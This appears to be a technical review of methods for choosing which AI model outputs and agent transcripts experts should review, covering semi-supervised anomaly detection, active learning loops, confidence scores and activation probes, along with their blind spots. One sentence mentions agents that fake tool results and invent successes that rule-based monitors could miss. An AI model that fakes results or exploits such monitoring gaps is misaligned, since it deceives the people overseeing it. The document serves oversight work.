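The published LatLapMED algorithm repeats both steps "until convergence" without defining a tolerance. A textbook EM algorithm never lowers its objective from one pass to the next, but that guarantee doesn't carry over directly because LatLapMED replaces part of the calculation with the neighbor graph. Hou and colleagues observed that the objective rose at every pass in their experiments. Anyone implementing the method has to decide when to stop, for example when the set of anomalies no longer changes or, if it keeps changing, after a fixed number of passes.

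The final decision for each point is

$$\hat y_i = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } \hat\eta_i = 0\\ \operatorname{sign} f(X_i) & \text{if } \hat\eta_i = 1. \end{cases}$$

Ordinary points are useless by definition, and the boundary classifies each anomaly only as useful or not. A team with a fixed amount of review time would still need to rank the anomalies. Sorting them by f(X_i) is a natural choice, but Hou and colleagues didn't test that ranking.

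### A point that the first pass misses

Suppose a team has 1,000 outputs and sets φ = 0.05, k = 2 and ρ = 1, so 50 outputs count as anomalies in every pass. Output P lies between Q, which an expert has labeled useful, and R, which nobody has labeled. Output S comes from a routine backup job, and so do its two nearest neighbors.

| Output | Distances to its two neighbors | Total in first pass | Total in second pass |
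|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 to Q, 1.2 to R | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Q | 1.0 to P, 2.1 to R | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| R | 1.2 to P, 2.1 to Q | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| S | 1.6 to each of two backups | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| *Total needed to be among the 50* | | 3.0 | 3.4 |

In the first pass, Q, R and S are anomalies, but P is not, because P has two close neighbors. A two-stage system would then discard P permanently.

LatLapMED next fits a boundary among the 50 anomalies. Suppose it places Q at a distance of 1.1 on the useful side and R, which resembles Q, at 1.3. It adds these distances as penalties to the edges from P, which grow to 1.0 + 1.1 = 2.1 and 1.2 + 1.3 = 2.5, so P's total rises to 4.6. The totals of other outputs near useful-looking anomalies also increase, which raises the threshold to 3.4. P is above the threshold, so it is now an anomaly. S gets no penalties because its neighbors are useless backups, so it returns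 to the ordinary outputs.

In the second fit, the links to Q and R raise P's score. If the new score is 0.9, the method labels P useful, but P does not lengthen its neighbors' edges in the third pass because 0.9 is below ρ. With a score of 1.1, P would lengthen them. A cluster of useful outputs can therefore enter the set of anomalies step by step, but so can a neighboring group of harmless outputs.

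An isolated useful output gains nothing from this procedure, because it has no useful neighbor to lengthen its edges. It has to be rare enough to qualify by itself, and points like P may even take its place. Hou and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that an anomaly's neighbors are most likely anomalies too. This is plausible for traffic from one piece of malware, but less so for a mistake that a model makes once.

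### What the tests found

Hou and colleagues compared LatLapMED with two-stage methods that combined one of three anomaly detectors with one of several classifiers. They also ran an "oracle", which received the true list of anomalies and only had to pick out the useful ones.

The simulated datasets had 7,000 points each, of which 5% were anomalies. The researchers ranked the anomalies with a formula based on random groups of features and counted the top quarter, about 88 points, as useful. They gave the methods labels for 30% of the useful points and for an equal number of useless anomalies. With three features, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across levels of recall, was 0.763 for LatLapMED and 0.692 for the best two-stage method. With six features, it was 0.479 for LatLapMED and 0.427 for the best two-stage method. When the researchers gave the classifiers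 the true anomalies, all performed about equally well, so LatLapMED's advantage came from finding the anomalies. In one comparison, later passes recovered more than half of the useful points that the first pass had missed.

The botnet tests used real traffic recorded at a Czech university in 2011. A botnet is a group of infected computers under someone else's control. For each of two scenarios, the researchers drew 40,000 flows (summaries of connections between machines): 38,000 of background traffic, 1,000 of known normal traffic and 1,000 from the botnet. They treated the botnet flows as useful anomalies and the known normal flows as useless ones, and gave the methods labels for 300 of each. The results below are averages over ten such draws, with φ chosen to keep false positives at around 1%.

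| Scenario and method | Recall | Precision | Unlabeled botnet flows found, out of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1, two-stage method with the best recall | 0.326 | 0.517 | about 26 |
| Scenario 1, LatLapMED | 0.598 | 0.619 | about 298 |
| Scenario 1, oracle | 0.654 | 0.821 | about 354 |
| Scenario 8, two-stage method with the best recall | 0.319 | 0.445 | about 19 |
| Scenario 8, LatLapMED | 0.822 | 0.651 | about 522 |
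| Scenario 8, oracle | 0.850 | 0.874 | about 550 |

The last column is an inference. Every two-stage method had a recall between 0.30 and 0.33, and the labels already covered 30% of the botnet flows, so the reported recall almost certainly counts the labeled flows as found. If so, the two-stage methods found almost no unlabeled botnet flows, and LatLapMED's advantage over them is larger than it appears from the reported recall.

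The failure of the two-stage methods, though, casts doubt on Hou and colleagues' explanation that LatLapMED succeeded because all malware is a statistical outlier. If the botnet flows had stood out under the distances used here, ordinary detectors should have caught more than a few percent of the unlabeled ones. More likely, a thousand flows from the same malware resemble each other closely, so they have near neighbors and don't look rare. They counted as anomalies in this test because of where they came from.

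The edge penalty may then have largely determined which flows counted as anomalies. For these data, the researchers used cosine distance, which compares the directions of two points and never exceeds 2. A penalty of 1 or more is large on that scale, so a flow could count as an anomaly just because it resembled a labeled botnet flow. The features also included the source and destination addresses as plain integers, so flows could be close together because they involved the same machines. If this explanation is right, LatLapMED succeeded here by overriding the rarity measure it is supposed to depend on.

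A comparison with an ordinary classifier could test that explanation, since the classifier would use the same labels but ignore rarity. Hou and colleagues argue that such classifiers do worse when labels are few, but they didn't include one in their experiments. All the methods they compared against start with an anomaly detector, except the oracle, which doesn't need one.

LatLapMED's gain was small on Reddit data. The researchers took 7,000 discussion communities and described each by its average number of users, average score and average number of paid awards. Communities in the extreme 3% of any one feature counted as anomalies, and the most controversial quarter of those counted as useful. LatLapMED found 105 of the 123 useful communities (recall 0.854), compared with 104 (0.846) for the best two-stage method and 103 (0.837) for several others. The best two-stage method also had slightly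 more false positives than LatLapMED. Even the oracle found only 107, so there was little room for improvement.

LatLapMED was slower than most of its competitors, but its running time is unlikely to matter much, since it took just under a minute to process 40,000 flows on an ordinary processor. Comparing every pair of points does become slow as their number grows, and the largest dataset Hou and colleagues mention handling had 100,000 points.

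### More labels than a review team would have

The 600 labels in the botnet tests cover only 1.5% of the flows, but that figure understates the work a team would need to do to collect them. The researchers could supply 300 botnet flows and 300 normal ones because they already knew which flows were which. A team that labeled 600 flows at random would get about 15 from the botnet, 15 from the known normal traffic and 570 from the background. It would have to read about 12,000 flows to find 300 from the botnet.

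The 570 background labels wouldn't fit the method either, because it assumes that every labeled point is an anomaly. A team that uses part of its budget to review a random share of outputs will mostly label ordinary ones. The team could require the minimum volume set to include those ordinary outputs, which seems a sensible extension, but Hou and colleagues didn't test that version.

The researchers also set φ to produce a particular false positive rate, and calculating that rate requires the true label of every point, which a review team wouldn't have. A team could choose φ based on the review time it has, but the reported results don't show how the method would perform if φ were chosen that way.

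The tests also had a high base rate. In the worked example at the start, 100 of 100,000 transcripts deserve attention, so there can't be 300 useful labels. Labeling 30% of the deserving transcripts would mean finding 30, which would take about 30,000 random readings. If the team had those 30 labels, and LatLapMED performed as it did on the unlabeled flows in scenario 1, LatLapMED would flag about 30 of the other 70 deserving transcripts, along with about 950 false positives. Only about 3% of the new flags would be worth reading, so a team with time for 200 reviews would again depend on how the list is ordered.

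Both scenarios also involved a single malware program, and the labels included hundreds of examples of its traffic. The tests therefore measured how well the method finds more of what experts had already identified. A second, unlabeled malware program would have shown whether the penalties for known threats push unknown threats down the list.

### When useful outputs are not rare

LatLapMED can only be as good as the assumption that useful outputs are rare, and that assumption failed in the Reddit test. The method wrongly flagged 338 communities as controversial anomalies, but 191 of them had controversy scores in the top 25%. Those 191 were false positives only because they weren't extreme in any of the three features. Counting them as useful would raise the precision from 24% to 67%.

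Hou and colleagues consider this promising because the method found useful points that weren't far out in the data. But the reported recall may leave out most of the highly controversial communities. If "top 25%" refers to all 7,000 communities, 1,750 were that controversial. Only about 490 communities were anomalies under the definition, so at least 1,260 of the most controversial ones could never count as useful, and missing them didn't lower the recall. Someone who wanted to read about controversies, whether or not they were anomalies, would have been badly served.

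Astronomers have had the same problem with features learned by neural networks. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (Lochner, 2026) compares two ways of describing galaxy images. The galaxies that volunteers had marked as odd mostly lie near the edge of the data when the images are described by hand-made measurements of shape, so an anomaly detector finds them. Features from a neural network group the odd galaxies into better clusters, but those clusters are deep inside the data. Lochner reports that this happens frequently with learned features.

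One response is to drop the rarity requirement. Lochner and Rudnick (2024), in *Astronomaly Protege*, trained a model to predict how interesting a person would find each image of a radio source, on a scale from 1 to 5, without first looking for anomalies. They tested it on 1,031 sources that Lochner had scored herself, including 86 that she gave a 4 or 5. After the model trained on scores for 100 sources, which the program selected as the most informative to score, its top 100 included 48 of the 86. An older method that combined hand-made features, anomaly detection and user feedback found 32. Ranking by a simple measure of complexity found 20, and a random list would contain about 8.

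The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two leading methods used different features as well as different rankings. But the older method also performed poorly when the researchers gave it the learned features, which suggests that its weakness was looking for outliers. The least interesting sources tended to be at the edges of that feature space. The new method also requires more reviewing than the figure of 100 sources implies. Its 100 training scores came from the same 1,031 sources, so a user would have to look at up to 200 images in all.

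These results matter for model outputs because an embedding is also a set of features learned by a neural network. Serious errors in transcripts could form a tight group in the middle of the data, and LatLapMED would then need labeled examples nearby to find them. There appears to be no published test of LatLapMED on AI model outputs. Hou and colleagues tested it on simulated points, network traffic and Reddit statistics.

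A team can test whether useful outputs tend to be rarer than others by having experts read a random sample of its model's outputs and comparing the rarity scores of the useful ones with the rest. If useful outputs turn up at all levels of rarity, the rarity score should be one factor in the ranking, not a requirement for being on the review list. If only a small share of outputs are useful, the sample may contain too few of them for a reliable comparison.

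### Learning from fewer labels

Most newer methods for learning from a few labels use neural networks. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), a comparison of anomaly detectors for auditing, summarizes two that researchers still use as standards. DeepSAD learns a representation that gathers normal data around a center and pushes labeled anomalies away from it. Deviation networks, or DevNet, train a network to produce an anomaly score directly from a few labeled anomalies. DeepSAD also accepts labels for normal data, so a team could in principle label backups as normal, and training would pull them toward the center.

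The number of labels in current tests is much closer to what a review team might have. *Universal Semantic Enhancement for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares methods on 42 tables of data, from areas such as medical diagnosis and financial fraud, and trains every method with only eight labeled anomalies per table. It describes 30 as the common number in earlier work. The comparison also includes the kind of classifier that is missing from Hou and colleagues' tests. This classifier treats the eight labeled anomalies as one class and all unlabeled data as the other, without measuring rarity. It takes a few lines of code, and any more elaborate method ought to beat it.

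Some unlabeled data is anomalous, so treating it all as normal teaches a classifier to ignore similar anomalies. In the tests with eight labels, hidden anomalies made up 2% of the unlabeled training data. *SetAD* (2025) raised that share from 2% to as much as 20% on six datasets. It reports that its method, which scores each point in the context of a group of others, was more robust than its competitors.

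Extra labels help. In *ICLAD* (2026), all but one of the methods that can learn from labels improved significantly as the share of labeled anomalies rose. ICLAD performed about as well as DevNet and a similar method when 1% of the anomalies had labels, and better than both from about 10%. But even 1% can be hard to reach. If only 100 transcripts deserve attention, 1% means labeling one of them. According to *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026), methods of this type are also sensitive to wrong labels and to changes in the data over time.

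*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the two-class method for minimum volume sets by training a classifier to separate normal data from a mixture of known anomalies and artificial points. The classifier learns from the known anomalies what to look for, while the artificial points cover sparse regions without labels. Compared with LatLapMED, this makes unfamiliar kinds of anomalies more likely to score high, including harmless oddities.

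*AnomalyMatch* (2025) treats finding rare objects in astronomical images as a classification problem with one very small class, using a few labels and many unlabeled images. As with Protege, the user's labels define the target, so an image doesn't have to be an outlier to rank high.

Each dataset in the standard benchmarks for the tabular methods has a class of anomalies, and a method does well if it separates that class from everything else. The benchmarks have no separate group of rare but useless cases, so a good result doesn't show that a method can tell a theft from a backup. LatLapMED's tests had such a group, which is a good reason to keep using their design, preferably with far fewer labels and an ordinary classifier for comparison.

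All these methods take the labels as given, but in practice the labels come from outputs near the top of an earlier ranking. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* raises the question of whether such labels help a review list reach new types of anomaly or only bring in more of the types that reviewers have already found. Its researchers know of nobody who has measured this.

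## Using each review to improve the next selection

A team doesn't have to fix its whole review list in advance. It can use each new label to change the ranking before it picks the next output:

1. Score every output and sort by score.
2. Show an expert an unread output, usually the one with the highest score.
3. Record the expert's label.
4. Adjust the scores to fit all the labels so far.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

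In active learning, a program picks the examples that people label. The best pick in step 2 depends on what the team wants from its reviews.

### Finding cases or improving the detector

A reviewer can find a useful output now, and the resulting label can improve the detector's later selections. Das, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery*, separate these two aims. Researchers usually judge active learning by how well the final classifier predicts labels on new data. Das and colleagues instead count the true anomalies the analyst has seen when the budget runs out.

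Suppose group A contains 10 outputs, each with a 50% chance of being useful, and labeling one tells reviewers nothing about the others. Group B contains 40 near copies of the same output, with a 20% chance that all of them are useful and an 80% chance that none are. If a team has one review left and wants to find a useful output, it should read from A. If it wants to improve its detector, it should read from B, because one label shows whether all 40 outputs are useful.

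With ten reviews left, both teams should start with B. Ten reviews of A would yield 5 useful outputs on average. A team that starts with B has a 20% chance of finding ten, and otherwise has nine reviews left for A, which yield 4.5 on average. The average for this plan is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6. With four reviews left, the two plans are equally good, and with fewer, reading only from A is better. The aims therefore conflict most when few reviews are left. A rule that always picks the output most likely to be useful doesn't account for how many reviews are left, and Das and colleagues describe their own rule as myopic for this reason.

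### Active anomaly discovery

Das and colleagues proposed active anomaly discovery (AAD), which starts with an ensemble, a set of simple detectors whose scores are combined. Their ensemble, Loda, consists of histograms. Each histogram combines a few randomly chosen features into one number and records how common each range of that number is. An output scores higher when its number falls in a rarer range. Loda weights all the histograms equally. AAD keeps the same histograms but gives more weight to those that pick out what the expert cares about.

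Let z_i be the list of scores that the detectors give output i, and let w be the list of weights. The combined score, w·z_i, multiplies each detector's score by its weight and adds up the results. The method also needs a threshold q, which is the score of the output ranked τn-th, where n is the number of outputs and τ is a guess at the share of anomalies. The default τ is 0.03. AAD tries to keep outputs labeled useful at or above q and outputs labeled useless below it. After each label, it computes q with the old weights and then finds the new weights that minimize

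$$\frac{C_A}{|U|}\sum_{i\in U}\max(0,\,q-w\cdot z_i)+\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\max(0,\,w\cdot z_j-q)+C_\xi\sum_{i\in U,\,j\in N}\max(0,\,w\cdot z_j-w\cdot z_i)+\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2 .$$

U is the set of outputs labeled useful, and N is the set labeled useless. The first sum penalizes useful outputs below the threshold, and the second penalizes useless outputs above it. The third penalizes every pair in which a useless output outranks a useful one. The last term keeps the weights close to w₀, Loda's equal starting weights, because those already work fairly well. By default, C_A is 100 and C_ξ is 1,000.

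This example shows one update with two detectors, one for unusual length and one for unusual tool use. AAD normally updates after every label, but to keep the example short, the team labels three outputs before the update. The equal weights are 0.71 each because AAD scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The threshold is 6.

| Output | Length score | Tool-use score | Label | Combined score before | Combined score after |
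|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | useless | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | useless | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | useful | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | none yet | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 6.5 | none yet | 6.0 | 5.4 |

Output 3 is correctly above the threshold. Outputs 1 and 2 are also above it, although they are useless, and output 1 ranks higher than output 3. Of the weights that remove these penalties, those closest to the old weights are about 0.52 for length and 0.67 for tool use. They lower output 1's score to exactly 6. AAD then rescales the weights to 0.61 and 0.79, which doesn't change the order of the outputs.

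Before the update, the expert would have read output 4 next. Now output 5 comes first, because it resembles the useful output. The update also lowered the ranking of every other transcript that stands out mainly for its length, including any dangerous ones.

Das and colleagues tested AAD on eight datasets and on smaller samples of four of them, with budgets of 60 or 100 labels. AAD always found more anomalies than Loda with fixed weights and was consistently among the best methods they compared. The labels came from the datasets and contained no mistakes, and anomalies made up between 0.9% and 7% of the data. Astronomers still use AAD. *SNAD* describes Coniferest, a software library that includes AAD and a newer algorithm with the same kind of feedback.

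*Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2019) replaced the histograms with an isolation forest. Each tree splits the data at random places until every point is alone, which takes fewer splits for unusual points. Each final region, called a leaf, gets its own weight. A forest of 100 trees typically has 4,000 to 7,000 leaves, so a label can lower the scores in one small region without lowering the score of everything that is unusual in the same feature. With 300 labels, this version found up to 250% more anomalies than the same forest without feedback.

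The 2019 paper also explains why reading the highest-scoring output can serve both aims. If useful outputs are rare and the initial ranking is decent, the boundary between useful and useless outputs lies near the top of the list. The outputs there are the most likely to be useful, but their labels are also the hardest to predict, so reviewing even a useless one helps to locate the boundary. The argument fails when the initial ranking is poor. On a set of weather records, for example, the forest's scores barely separated the anomalies from the rest.

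### Batches with more than one kind of output

An expert may prefer to label several outputs in one sitting. If a team simply takes the top three, they may be near copies, and the second and third labels will then teach the detector little. Das and colleagues use the leaves of the forest to avoid this:

1. Take the ten highest-scoring unread outputs.
2. Among the leaves that contribute most to their scores, find the set with the smallest total volume that still covers all ten outputs.
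3. Pick the highest-scoring output, then add outputs whose leaves overlap as little as possible with those of the outputs already picked, until there are three.

On most datasets, the analyst saw more classes of data in these batches than in either the top three outputs or three random picks from the top ten. On the datasets for which Das and colleagues show discovery rates, the analyst found about as many anomalies with these batches as by always reading the single top output. However, a batch can only be as varied as the ten candidates it is drawn from, so if all ten show the same fault, the batch will too.

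### Searching for rare categories

Pelleg and Moore (2004), in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*, aimed instead to show the expert at least one example of every category as early as possible. They describe an astronomer whose theories explain 99.9% of the objects in a sky survey. Of the remaining 0.1%, 99% are boring anomalies such as satellite trails, so only one object in 100,000 is worth studying. The expert names each object's category instead of marking it useful or useless, and can add or change categories at any time. Pelleg and Moore found that users minded this less than having to mark everything as "bad" without saying why.

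Their program fits a mixture model, which describes the data as overlapping clusters, and refits it after each round of labels. They compared several ways to choose what the expert sees next.

Choosing the points that fit the whole model worst tends to select noise. In one illustration, 100 points form a small circle inside a large X-shaped cloud of 2,000. The points at the tips of the X fit worst, so the expert would have to label nearly all of them before seeing any from the circle. Choosing the points that the model can't assign confidently to one cluster also fails, because those points lie between clusters the model already has and rarely belong to a new category.

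Pelleg and Moore's own rule, interleaving, goes through the clusters in turn and selects the point assigned to each that fits it worst. A small group that looks ordinary in the data as a whole can stand out within a single cluster. The rule also selects 20 points from one extra component, spread evenly over the whole space, for every point it selects from an ordinary cluster.

On space shuttle data with seven classes, interleaving needed five rounds to show the expert every class, while the next best method needed eleven. In a catalog of 1.4 million sky objects, it reached the smallest class, which had just 24 members, after about 250 labels. Random selection would need about 58,000 on average. But on a noisy dataset about abalone, random selection did best in the long run. These tests counted only whether the expert had seen each class, assuming that one or a few examples are enough to recognize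 the rest of it. That measure is reasonable for a team looking for new kinds of model failure, but a team that has to find every instance of a known failure needs a different one.

### Covering the data with a few labels

In *Deep Anomaly Detection under Labeling Budget Constraints*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) aim only to improve the final detector. They prove that, under certain conditions, a ranking that is correct for the labeled outputs is also correct for the unlabeled ones. Suppose that every unlabeled output lies within a distance δ of a labeled output of the same type, and that the anomaly score changes by at most λ per unit of distance. An unlabeled anomaly can then score at most δλ below its labeled neighbor, and an unlabeled normal output at most δλ above its own. If every labeled anomaly outscores every labeled normal output by at least 2δλ, every unlabeled anomaly scores at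 least as high as every unlabeled normal output.

A smaller δ makes the condition easier to meet, so the labels should cover the data as evenly as possible. Li and colleagues pick the first output at random. After that, an output's chance of being picked rises with its distance from the nearest one already picked. They choose the whole set at once and train only after collecting all the labels. They report that this worked better than a version of their method that selected outputs in several rounds.

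With 20 labels on each of 11 image collections, Li and colleagues' detector reached an average area under the ROC curve of 84.3%. The best of eight competitors reached 78.3%, and two that labeled the highest-scoring images reached 77.3% and 77.6%. Li and colleagues also trained their detector differently, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the selection rule. On four tables of data with ten labels each, the best competitor randomly chose which items to label.

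The training data in these tests contained 10% anomalies, so even 20 random picks would include about two. In the earlier example, with 100 transcripts worth reviewing among 100,000, a spread-out sample of 20 could easily contain none. The condition in the proof would then fail, because it requires a labeled anomaly near every unread one.

### Tests on language models

Much recent work on choosing model outputs to label has a third aim, which is to estimate how well a model performs overall. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) is one example. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) instead uses its budget to find failures that a first round of tests missed.

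*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate selection rule for each of these purposes. It predicts whether a target model will fail on a test question from other models' results on the test. To estimate the average failure rate, it picks the question that most reduces the uncertainty of the average. That choice doesn't depend on the results so far, so a team could draw up the whole list in advance. To find failures, it keeps only the questions on which failure seems likely enough, then picks the one whose result is most uncertain. Each new result changes the predictions, so this choice has to be made one question at a time.

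*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studies how to learn the boundary of a single group of errors by asking an annotator whether each selected example belongs to the group. On one group in a dataset of online comments, picking the examples the classifier was least sure about worked better than picking diverse or random ones. One classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels. Pelleg and Moore found uncertain examples worse than random ones, but their task was to discover unknown categories, whereas labels near a boundary help to refine a category that someone has already found.

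When transcripts are long, someone must also choose which part an expert should read. *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) selects single decisions. It runs an AI agent on the same task eight times and looks for points where different runs were in the same state but took different actions. It then measures how closely the action is tied to the run's final result. If four runs took one action and four took another, and each action led to its own result, the score is 1 bit. If all eight ended the same way, the score is 0, since the choice made no difference. The method doesn't require knowing which result is correct, so it still works when every run fails.

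An expert uses the selected decisions to write a short rule for the agent. In one comparison, accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points with this selection method and by 8.2 points with random selection. But under the final test procedure, the gains after one round were indistinguishable across all four selection methods that Liu and colleagues tried. They conclude that the ranking of decisions has little effect on the training loop. The expert was itself a model, Claude Opus, and they didn't test whether a person would write the same rules.

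*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a study of industrial image inspection, found no significant difference between active and passive selection in any of 15 product categories. Its review budget was large enough to cover all the detector's errors in either order, which may explain the result. The order matters much more when reviewers run out of time before they reach all the errors, as they usually do with transcripts.

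### Where the loop goes wrong

**Early labels affect which transcripts get reviewed later.** In the AAD example, two "useless" labels lowered the score of every transcript that was unusual mainly for its length. If a dangerous one falls below the cutoff, nobody reads it, so no later label corrects the weights. The pull toward equal weights limits this effect, but in the tree version that pull weakens as labels accumulate, and after 100 labels it is a tenth as strong as after ten. For time series, *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) adds random picks from every band of scores to the top-ranked ones, which serves the same purpose as a random share.

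**The first reviews may find nothing useful.** If each review independently has probability p of finding a useful output, the team needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one. In the worked example at the start, 7.4% of the flagged transcripts deserved attention, so the team would need 39 reviews. Without the detector, it would need about 3,000.

Until a reviewer labels an output useful, AAD treats the output at the threshold as useful and tries to rank the useless ones below it. With 100,000 transcripts and τ = 0.03, the threshold falls at the 3,000th transcript in the ranking. If only 100 transcripts deserve attention, that one is almost certainly useless. Das and colleagues found that AAD isn't sensitive to τ between 0.01 and 0.10, but their datasets had a far higher proportion of anomalies. A team that already knows of a relevant case can avoid the problem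 by entering it as the first label.

Wrong labels can do lasting damage. Suppose a team using AAD has labeled two outputs useful and ten useless. The threshold penalties give each useful label a weight of 100/2 = 50 and each useless label a weight of 1/10, so a mistaken "useful" counts 500 times as much as a correct "useless". Mistakenly labeling a useful output "useless" is harder to notice because it moves similar outputs down the list, making experts less likely to review the outputs that could reveal the mistake.

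Selection can also favor items with bad labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) investigated why its method failed for one model on a set of sentences with sentiment labels. Of the 45 sentences whose labels had the lowest probability under the model, 75% were mislabeled. The failure disappeared after the researchers removed 136 suspicious sentences, including those 45. A team that has time for a few second readings could therefore start with the labels that conflict most with the scores.

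Reviewers sometimes disagree because their interests differ, not because one of them made a mistake. *Anomaly detection in Fink* (2026) describes an AAD system for astronomy that had collected reactions from 31 volunteers, with more than 700 in each of two color bands. Among the classes with enough reactions, eclipsing binary stars were the only one that every expert consistently considered ordinary. The project now plans a separate model for each expert's interests.

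When developers fix one fault in the model under review, others become more prominent, and old transcripts can't show them, so Liu and colleagues collect new runs after every update. Old results can also mislead. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, including results from dissimilar models increased the error of a performance estimate by up to 100 times.

For data that arrives continuously, Das and colleagues compare how new and old data spread over the leaves of each tree. If at least 10 of 100 trees show an unusually large difference, the program replaces those trees. The new trees start with default weights, so the program loses what the old ones had learned from the experts. This check can't detect a change in what matters to the reviewers. For example, a strange but harmless tool call may become dangerous when the agent gets access to a payment system. The transcripts may look the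 same as before, so only a new review can show that the old label no longer applies.

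## Scores for language model answers and transcripts

Besides anomaly scores, teams now use four other kinds of score for model outputs. These measure signs of trouble, error or danger, so a team can rank outputs by them alone or combine them with rarity.

| Score | Input | Computation | Added cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules over behavior | Messages and the log of tool calls | Match phrases, count failed or repeated calls | Almost nothing | Smooth runs with a wrong result |
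| Confidence | The answer and its token probabilities, or repeated answers | Average the probabilities, ask the model if it was right, or count matching repeats | Nothing, one extra pass, or several extra answers | Errors the model makes every time |
| Probe | The model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text | Apply a small classifier trained on labeled examples | Almost nothing | Cases unlike the training examples |
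| Judge with a rubric | The text and written criteria | A second model reads the text and grades it | One or more model calls over the whole text | Errors beyond the judge's own ability |

### Rules over behavior

*Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) defines seven patterns that a program can find in a transcript without calling a model. Four come from the conversation: the user corrects or rephrases a request, the agent keeps giving nearly the same reply, the user gives up or asks for a human, or the user expresses satisfaction. Two come from the tool calls: a call returns nothing usable, or the agent repeats calls without making progress. The seventh covers outside problems such as rate limits and outages. The paper leaves it out when selecting transcripts because it reflects the surrounding system rather than the agent's decisions.

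The program looks for telltale phrases in the user's messages, allowing for typos, and scans the sequence of tool calls for repeats and cycles. It then combines six of the patterns into one score. The paper gives no formula for that score, so another team would have to choose its own weights.

The test used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers. Chen and colleagues drew three sets of 100 transcripts from its public archive: one at random, one of transcripts with at least ten user messages, and one using the signals. Three annotators who knew such agents well labeled all 300 in shuffled order, without knowing which method had selected each one. A transcript counted as informative if at least two annotators thought it gave a developer enough evidence for a plausible idea about improving the agent.

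| Selection | Informative overall | Among failed runs | Among successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 28 of 37 (76%) | 26 of 63 (41%) |
| Ten or more user messages | 74% | 59 of 70 (84%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Signals | 82% | 50 of 52 (96%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |

The signals clearly beat random choice, but their lead over choosing long conversations could be due to chance (p = 0.232). Choosing long conversations by counting user messages takes one line of code and gives most of the gain, partly because it selects failed runs, which are usually informative anyway. If every method had drawn the same mix of failed and successful runs as random choice, the rates would be 78% for the signals, 63% for long conversations and 54% for random choice.

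The annotators often disagreed. One found 57% of the transcripts informative and another 74%. Their agreement was 0.477 on Gwet's AC1, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Every annotator labeled transcripts from all three methods, so a lenient annotator would raise all three rates and the comparison should still be fair. But the 82% figure depends on who the annotators were.

The customers in τ-bench are language models, which may show less frustration or gratitude than real people. This matters for rules based on detecting both. Chen, Hafeez and Paracha all work for DigitalOcean, a cloud computing company, so a test by an outside group on real conversations would be valuable.

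Most importantly, a transcript can be informative to a developer without being harmful. Of the 82 informative transcripts that the signals selected, 49 were informative mainly because of the agent's use of tools, 31 because of how it handled the conversation, and 2 because they were exemplary successes. Nobody rated how serious the problems were. Informative transcripts were also very common, at 54% of the total, so even a perfect method could have done only 1.85 times as well as random choice. The signals did 1.52 times as well. In the worked example at the start, where one transcript in 1,000 deserves attention, a 1.52-fold improvement would raise the expected number found in 200 reviews from 0.2 to 0.3. The signals might do much better on rare dangers, but this test did not measure that.

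Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rules miss transcripts that read smoothly but contain false statements. The rules could also miss faked tool results like those METR found, if the agent invents a success and continues working. When an agent works without a user, only the rules about tool calls apply.

### Confidence

A model's confidence may help reviewers find errors that leave no trace in its behavior. *Confidently Wrong* tests several ways to measure confidence, using three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and about 6,100 questions on company filings from the FinQA dataset. The measure that takes the least compute is the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, which it computes anyway. Another is to show the model its own answer and compare the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false". This self-assessment takes one more pass over the question and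 answer. The measure that takes the most compute is to ask the same question eight more times and count how many of the answers match.

Confidence doesn't help find errors that a model makes every time. This study counted an answer as confident if all eight repeats matched it, and between 15% and 23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. Among these answers, the best single score based on the output had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.55 to 0.63. Asking the question more often wouldn't help much, since the repeats already agree.

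### Probes

The same study trained a probe for each model. The probe takes the activations from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and averages them over all the tokens of the answer. It then computes a score by multiplying the averages by weights learned from answers that a program had graded as right or wrong. Since the model produces the activations anyway, the probe adds only one small multiplication per answer.

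The table shows what share of the errors reviewers would find by checking the 20% of answers with the worst scores. "Combined" is a classifier trained on the self-assessment and three measures of token probability.

| Model | Errors counted | Self-assessment | Combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All | 37% | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | Confident | 23% | 25% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 36% | 38% | 38% |
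| Llama-3.1-8B | Confident | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | All | 32% | 38% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Confident | 22% | 22% | 33% |

For every model, the probe caught more of the confident errors than the output-based scores did. Its advantage was largest when the model had found the right figures but made a calculation error, or got the sign wrong.

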